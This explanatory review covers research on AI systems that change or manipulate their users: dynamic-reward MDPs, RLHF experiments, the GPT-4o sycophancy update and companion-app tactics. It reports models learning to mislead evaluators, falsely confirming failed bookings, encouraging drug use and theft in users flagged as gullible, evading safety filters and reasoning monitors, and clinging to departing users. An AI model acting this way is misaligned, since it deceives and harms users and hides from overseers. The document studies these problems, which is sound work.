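Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and one fixed reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything in a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state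 s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The system can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same event can earn different rewards depending on the person's cognitive state.

In the paper's main example, a system can push conspiracy content at a user called Bob or do nothing. Pushing the content makes or keeps him a believer, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His reward depends on whether he is judging as a believer or in his natural state.

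| | System does nothing | System pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's rewards, each based on his judgement when he gives it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and it is close to what a recommender does when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks. The first push lowers the total by 100 because Bob judges it in his natural state, but every later push adds 100 because he judges it as a believer.

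| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and pushing earns 100H − 200. Pushing earns more at any horizon longer than two steps, although Bob would have rejected it at the start.

A defender of real-time reward can answer that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes rewards from different versions of a person can be compared, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting Bob in his natural state raise his penalty to match the horizon would not help either, since the believer could raise his reward in return, and the two could continue indefinitely.

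They also give an example in which maximizing the sum of rewards goes against the preferences of both versions of a person. Before the change, the person assigns 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence. After it, the person assigns 25 to doing nothing and 20 to influence. Both versions prefer doing nothing by 5 points. But over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The system influences the person because the changed person assigns higher rewards.

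### Judging by the person as they were

If the system judges everything by Bob's initial preferences, it gains nothing by changing them later. It leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when training begins, the best policy is to push at every step. If he drifts back to his natural state by himself, the system will push him into belief again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh feedback may not fix it, because a Bob whom the system has kept a believer will ask it to keep pushing.

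Judging a system by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the person keeps them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

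Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his natural self would always want the system to do nothing, while his believer self would always want it to push.

More careful mathematics will not settle the matter. In another of the paper's examples, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She hates the nudges at the time, but when she is energised she is glad of them and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's, so any general rule that has the trainer nudge her also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the system to treat the two cases differently, but the payoffs leave out the facts that distinguish them.

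### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts as a would-be poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Push | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Push | Push until the last step |
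| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they would have changed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
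| ParetoUD | Every version, each compared with doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues consider that objective the most permissive, since it gives no weight to anything the person thought before the system influenced them.

Privileged reward would be harmless if the designer knew which version of the person to trust. Researchers have shown that, in general, a person's biases and preferences cannot both be learned from behaviour alone, which makes it hard to find their true preferences by correcting their feedback for bias. Another approach is to ask what the person would want if fully informed and perfectly calm, but nobody is ever in that state.

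ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it chooses one that no other allowed policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. This can permit a good deal of influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But for Bob, Derek and Diana, ParetoUD allows only doing nothing, and constrained real-time reward is equally cautious in most of the paper's examples.

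The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk influence people would not want or are too cautious to be very useful. Its examples are tiny and use payoffs the authors chose, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real users.

### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers have recommended short planning horizons because a system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to change a person and benefit later. Others have reported cases where a longer horizon removed a bad incentive. Carroll and colleagues show that either a shorter or a longer horizon can remove such an incentive.

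The discussion group can illustrate the case for short horizons. Suppose the onlookers don't enjoy their first quarrel, so the baiting question scores only 4 that evening, for its quality. That evening gives them a taste for quarrels, and from then on the baiting question scores its usual 9. The careful question always scores 7. A program that counts only tonight's rating asks the careful question. Over two evenings, baiting earns 4 + 9 = 13 and the careful question earns 14. Over three, baiting earns 22 and the careful question earns 21, so a program that counts all three evenings asks the baiting question and gives the onlookers a taste for quarrels.

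Suppose instead that quarrels amuse the onlookers from the start but sour the mood, so that any question asked the next evening scores 5 points less. A program that counts only tonight's score asks the baiting question, which scores 9, over a careful one, which scores 7. A program that counts tonight and tomorrow does better to ask a careful question tonight and the baiting one tomorrow, for 7 + 9 = 16 points, than to bait twice, for 9 + 4 = 13. If it makes a new two-evening plan every night, it always postpones the baiting question to the next evening and so never asks it.

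Clickbait follows the second pattern, since it wins the click but loses the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, such as building a habit, so a change that reduces clickbait could also reward the system for making users addicted.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that the best policy under real-time reward always changes the person if the horizon is long enough and the changed person can give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever would. The proof assumes that the person can change only once and cannot change back, and that chance plays no part.

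The horizon is not always easy to identify either. Suppose a platform trains a model to predict how long a viewer will keep watching in a session, always shows the video with the highest prediction, retrains on the results and repeats. The system only ever chooses the next video, but under mild assumptions the repeated cycle converges on the policy that a long-range planner would choose. Retraining plays the same role here as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

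### When influence is manipulation

Changing somebody is the whole purpose of a teacher or a therapist, so an account of manipulation has to exclude some influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identified four criteria in earlier definitions:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as though it had planned how the influence would serve its objective, and does so systematically, not by chance.
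- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The first two criteria, incentive and intent, are not enough on their own to identify manipulation. An AI tutor that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and it has to act on that incentive to be useful. Under a proposal to call all intentional influence manipulation, every good tutor would therefore count as manipulative. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a language model can copy manipulative tactics from the novels and web pages in its training data without gaining any reward from them. Intent is useful for excluding accidents, such as a system trying something covert and harmful once while exploring at random, but researchers do not agree on how to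 measure intent.

Covertness is a better test, but it needs a limit. The pupil knows that the tutor is trying to teach fractions but not why one exercise came before another. If not knowing that were enough to make a system covert, nearly all software would be covert. Carroll and Chan's group do not settle whether a person must know how the system decides, how its makers trained it, or only that it exists. The tutor example suggests that knowing a system's aim matters more than knowing how it works.

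A therapy patient usually knows the aim and has asked for the change, so the difficulty is defining harm. If every significant change from the patient's state on arrival counts as harm, so does recovery. It is more sensible to compare the patient with how they would have been without the therapy, but nobody observes that. This comparison also leaves open which version of the patient should judge. Carroll and Foote's paper imagines a chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them later. By his initial judgement, it has done him no harm.

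Openly offering true reasons is the clearest case of acceptable influence. Carroll and Chan's group considers people persuaded if they know about the influence and accept it, and coerced if they know about it but don't accept it. Manipulation requires some concealment, but true statements can also conceal an aim. For example, someone who wants you to miss a flight can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. Influence that bypasses reasons doesn't always seem manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking may tell smokers nothing new, but they hide nothing.

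Making organ donation the default raises registrations, partly because people do not bother to change a form. It does this without giving people reasons to donate. The result is arguably good, but critics object that the default bypasses people's deliberation. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm.

The discussion program meets all four criteria in how it treats the two members who quarrel, if nobody has told them how it picks its questions. The onlookers who come to enjoy quarrels are a harder case, because they have more fun by their new standards but have lost what they used to consider good discussions.

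Carroll and Chan's group suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier question seems safer, because the influence that changed people could also lead them to approve of the change.

### Helping people who change

Friends, parents and doctors also have no agreed theory of what they owe to a person whose wishes will change. Yet, as Carroll and Foote's group point out, people generally manage to help one another in ways that others find acceptable. The group compares this with voting, where theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement, but societies still hold elections. An AI assistant may likewise need only an acceptable trade-off, not a provably best one.

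This is a good reason not to despair over the eight objectives, but it does not justify how developers train systems now. A friend who talks Bob out of a conspiracy theory is not adding up Bob's future ratings. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), alignment methods still tend to target a fixed set of values or the preferences they currently infer for a user.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how preferences change. They argue that influence is unavoidable, because people form many of their preferences through the tools they use and even the questions others ask them. For example, the same medical odds appeal more when a doctor states them as survival rates than as mortality rates. Institutions also shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance or public health campaigns discourage smoking. Kanwal and Tran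 therefore want preference changes to be coherent, to be endorsed on reflection by the people affected, to rest on sound knowledge, to be subject to limits that guard against manipulation, and to leave people more capable of choosing under uncertainty.

Requiring endorsement on reflection may not protect Bob, because once he holds his new beliefs, he might endorse them however long he reflects. Requiring sound knowledge does distinguish him from Diana, because his new preferences depend on false claims and hers do not. The basic DR-MDP does not record whether a belief is true, but a designer could account for this by judging each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Someone would then have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy for many conspiracy theories but much harder for most of what a political feed contains.

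## Users moved by flattery, emotion and false reports

Bob, his conspiracy feed and his payoffs are invented. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments with paid raters and simulated users to test whether training on human approval teaches a system to influence the people who give it. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on the public.

### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question, chose between two possible answers, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem (34 on average).

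The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged arguments of this kind without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers watched evaluators work and found that they wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this in the training reward by giving a point to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

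Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for accurate judgements. Their approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely rose in any.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
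|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After the task-specific training, the evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers. The trained reading model picked out or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others.

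Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because the developers of such a model would not have asked for it. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on unintended sophistry.

Three minutes is too short to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. More time might have helped them. The programming reward also copied the evaluators' shortcuts from the start, which made those shortcuts easy to exploit. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers but defend them more skillfully, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

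### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training rewards only tactics that work on the average rater. A model that learns from its own users can use each user's messages and sometimes a stored memory of that user. Williams and colleagues studied how a chatbot uses that information.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down judge one answer at a time, whereas standard RLHF needs people to compare two answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. It adjusts the model so that the good ones become more likely and the bad ones less likely. They repeated it in rounds:

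1. The current chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the simulated user is to give each one. A user equally likely to give a 6 or an 8 produces a reward of 7.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
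4. KTO updates the chatbot on these examples, and the next round begins with the updated version.

The researchers derived the thumbs from ratings because language models were very bad at following instructions to press a thumb only occasionally. Training stopped when the ratings stopped rising. The chatbot's replies vary at random, and each round reinforces whatever variation the users liked, without any search for manipulative tactics.

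In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and made clear that they wanted permission to carry on. They rated the chatbot highly when it supported them, so it learned to do so. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was considering taking medicine from her pharmacy to sell for gambling money. The trained chatbot praised the plan and gave her tips on avoiding notice.

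In the booking setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event tickets. The booking software always returned an error that the user could not see, and users rated the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it cast doubt on whether the user should go at all, or ignored the error and asked for more details.

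In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking or neglecting their medication. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the harmful action.

In the political setting, the chatbot worked out the user's opinion from the question. It was already fairly agreeable before training, and afterwards it strongly agreed with even the most extreme views.

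The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some cases in the advice setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model, developed it too. The behaviour also spread between settings, as a chatbot trained only to give advice consistently lied about bookings.

These tactics affect the rating through different causal paths. The chatbot in the political setting pleases the evaluator. The false booking report changes what the evaluator believes, and works because the rating comes before the user reaches the airport. In the advice setting, the advice leads the user to smoke a cigarette, which improves their mood and therefore the rating. The damage from smoking is a by-product, since it comes too late to affect the rating.

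### Singling out the users who can be gamed

Williams and colleagues accepted that most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as theft, so they divided its users into "gameable" ones, who did reward it, and others who did not. The chatbot's stored notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice.

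Invented ratings can illustrate why being rare did not protect gameable users. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Advise everyone soundly | 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04 |

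If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, treating them differently beats any single policy, however small the gameable group is. The average rises by only 0.08, so a company that watched the average would hardly notice.

The chatbot could identify gameable users without a description of them as gullible. In one variant, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to go by the colour faster than it had learned from the original notes. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful. In another variant, the two groups opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

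The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger, usually planted by an attacker, that makes a model misbehave. Here, ordinary training on ratings created the trigger. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity contain nothing that would set it off, and they often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

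The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply. One simulated user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot reasoned that a small dose would help him keep his job, and told him to take one. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it helped him plan a week without the drug.

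In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and they warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Their instructions also pushed the model very hard to state its motives. Still, a monitor that searched this reasoning for an openly stated wish to harm users would have missed nearly all of these cases.

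### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety examples from public collections of conversations that people had judged for harmfulness to every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's results on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

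They then had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was always best, and their benefits weren't always additive.

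In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter model could see the booking error and had explicit instructions that hiding errors is deception, but it let these conversations through. A traveller would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never learn why the chatbot had advised against the trip.

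The discussion group would have the same difficulty. Suppose a moderator deletes every evening with an open quarrel from the records the program learns from. Some baiting questions lead only to icy politeness, which the moderator leaves in the records. The politeness amuses the onlookers enough to add 4 points, so a day with such a question scores 4 + 4 = 8 and still beats the careful question's 7. The filter works only if it catches every reaction that adds more than 3 points to a baiting question's own 4.

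### What simulated users can show

No real person took part in these experiments. The ratings came from language models following instructions, and GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful most of the replies were. The researchers acknowledge that real booking software does not always fail and that harmful actions do not usually lead to better ratings later in a conversation. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.

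They also argue that the targeting result makes realism less important, because it is enough for a small minority of real users to give ratings of this kind. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that the chatbot can recognise these users from what it knows, that they press the button, and that their ratings still influence the chatbot when mixed with a company's other signals. In most of these experiments, the chatbot had no other reward. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns, so the study provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want.

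Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits their results, but these platforms also differ from ordinary assistants in the people they attract and the characters they offer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

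Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares the ratings and usage of people given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

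The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied on the same user reactions as the new reward. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up during training will do the same during the test. The offline evaluations did not rely on those reactions, but they measured other things, so the testers' unease was the only warning.

The day before it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgements and to let volunteers try some models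 before release.

Both accounts appeared within about a week of the release, so they describe plans, not results. On the cause, OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards agreement. The episode is good evidence that a model can become markedly more flattering while user metrics look good, but weaker evidence of how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

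### What to do with users' reactions

A/B tests can mislead even without flattery, because a model influences what its users ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Two models each produce a usable draft of a routine email 90% of the time. Model A's drafts are mostly bland, so its users stick to routine requests. Model B's are mostly excellent, so its users start trusting it with difficult emails, where it succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 30% for model A.

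If 100 people use each model, 90 come back for a second request. Model A then succeeds on 72 of 80 routine requests and 3 of 10 difficult ones, or 83.3% overall. Model B succeeds on 9 of 10 routine requests and 56 of 80 difficult ones, or 72.2% overall. Model B does as well on routine requests and better on difficult ones, but its overall success rate is lower. A system that learned from this overall rate could raise it by steering people towards easy requests, much like the traffic system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easy to reach. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate on each kind of task.

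Ignoring users' reactions altogether would avoid these problems but throw away useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to hard questions and asked models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. Complaints from real conversations raised it from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

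They then selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had solved the problem, and had a strong model judge which revision was better. In the real conversations, it preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are uncertain because the model that decided whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with a human check. In a separate test on the planted errors, a model also judged less accurately on questions where it had needed a complaint to find the error.

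This is a problem for plans to replace users with model judges, or to filter users' ratings with them. But it doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied written complaints in which users said what was wrong with an answer, or at least that something was, and used them to revise that one answer. A thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased, and repeated training on such ratings rewards whatever pleases users.

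### Companions that hold on to their users

Some systems earn more the longer people use them, whether or not anyone rates them. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and they keep people using them by appealing to their emotions. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines "social reward hacking" as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape what a user wants and perceives, in a way that serves short-term rewards in the AI's objective over the user's long-term psychological well-being. Such rewards include longer conversations, more personal disclosures and better ratings.

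This definition requires harm to well-being, so flattery that wins an undeserved thumbs-up and does no lasting harm is feedback gaming but not social reward hacking. Kirk and colleagues give sycophancy and emotional tactics to discourage a user from ending a relationship as examples, and they worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intends. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also uses the term, and adds that it is difficult to apply in practice because the same behaviour may look like reward hacking to one user and not to another.

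De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages each way with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and classified the replies.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental health app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The companions told users they were leaving too soon, claimed to need them, hinted that they would miss something or, in role-play, refused to let them go.

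The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who each talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
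| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Protests that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint about one more thing, and anger explained much of the extra writing after the other replies. People did not stay for enjoyment, and in about three-quarters of the 250 conversations where they wrote back to a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint made people more curious without raising their expected enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

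Time spent is a bad score here because it counts people who are trying to leave as satisfied customers. In a further experiment, people read such an exchange and gave their reactions. The needy and coercive replies made them say they would be more likely to quit the app, while the hint made no significant difference. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop the cruder tactics and keep the hint, which held people longest.

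The audit doesn't show what caused the replies. A company may have trained its model for engagement or instructed it to discourage goodbyes, and a model can also pick up clinging behaviour from fiction in its training data. One wellness app without such replies is weak evidence that commercial design makes the difference. The experiments also used paid participants who had no history with the companion, whereas real users may have talked to theirs for months.

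*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) measured how 120 participants reacted to replies that the researchers had generated to manipulate them. It combined compliance, poorly judged trust and emotional reaction into an index from 0 to 1. Replies that used fear, scarcity or time pressure averaged 0.53, against 0.22 for neutral ones. Appeals to authority scored slightly higher, at 0.58, so emotional appeals were not the only kind that affected participants.

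The evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) spoke to 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. One companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it. Another responded to a student tired of studying by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

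In the most extreme case, an AI companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, which frightened her enough to put her off such relationships. Another user had based that character on a person with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have more to do with the role than with any reward score. Chen and Hiniker conducted 16 interviews and recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, so their study can't show how common any of this is.

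Several participants also valued their companions, which made them feel understood or less alone. One turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree with her. She said that if she told it about a problem with her boyfriend, it would say she was right and he was wrong. She enjoyed having someone on her side, and the boyfriend, a third party, had no influence on the score.

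## Quarrels and outrage: harm to people who do not give the score

People often consult a chatbot about somebody who is not in the conversation, such as a partner, flatmate or colleague. The chatbot gets only the user's side of the story, and only the user can rate the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects the user's willingness to make peace.

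### Flattery at another person's expense

The researchers studied social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions or self-image whether or not the user deserves it. This is broader than agreeing with a false statement. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still flatters them.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Among replies that took a clear position, the models on average endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

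Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong, and the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, which included lying about having sent documents and copying a former supervisor's signature. The forum's voters may have unusual standards, but the result held when the researchers used other judges, such as paid online workers.

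Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

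| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet the flattered participants rated the chatbot's replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

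The experiments measured intentions and letters, so they can't show how many real friendships suffered. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had looked at neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

For a system trained on such ratings, the harm to the absent person is a by-product. The flattering reply would still earn the higher rating if that person were never going to get an apology, whatever the chatbot said, so the missing apology itself adds nothing to the rating. The higher rating probably comes from the user's feeling of being in the right. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and leaving it out may be part of what makes them pleasant to read.

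This could change if the chatbot's score depended on return visits. A user whose quarrel continues has more to complain about and may return more often, so prolonging the conflict could raise the score. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back, but did not test whether a continuing conflict brings them back.

### Facebook's points for comments

Quarrels under a post can directly raise a social media feed's score, because the people quarrelling write comments, and the platform counts comments. In January 2018, a change to Facebook's News Feed gave comments much more weight. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said the aim was to get people to interact with friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for their well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

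The company had another reason, according to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new system measured "meaningful social interactions" in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The emoji reactions included an angry face. Nieman Lab (2021), a Harvard site that covers journalism, explains that Facebook gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made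 a stronger emotional impression.

Suppose the discussion group's program were scored with these points. A careful question that gets 100 likes and ten thoughtful comments earns 100 + 300 = 400 points before the multipliers. A baiting question that gets no likes but leads two members to write ten long comments each earns 20 × 30 = 600. Unlike in the original example, the two who quarrel are evaluators here because their comments produce the score, although they never get to say whether they were glad of the quarrel. Anyone they insult who does not reply is a third party.

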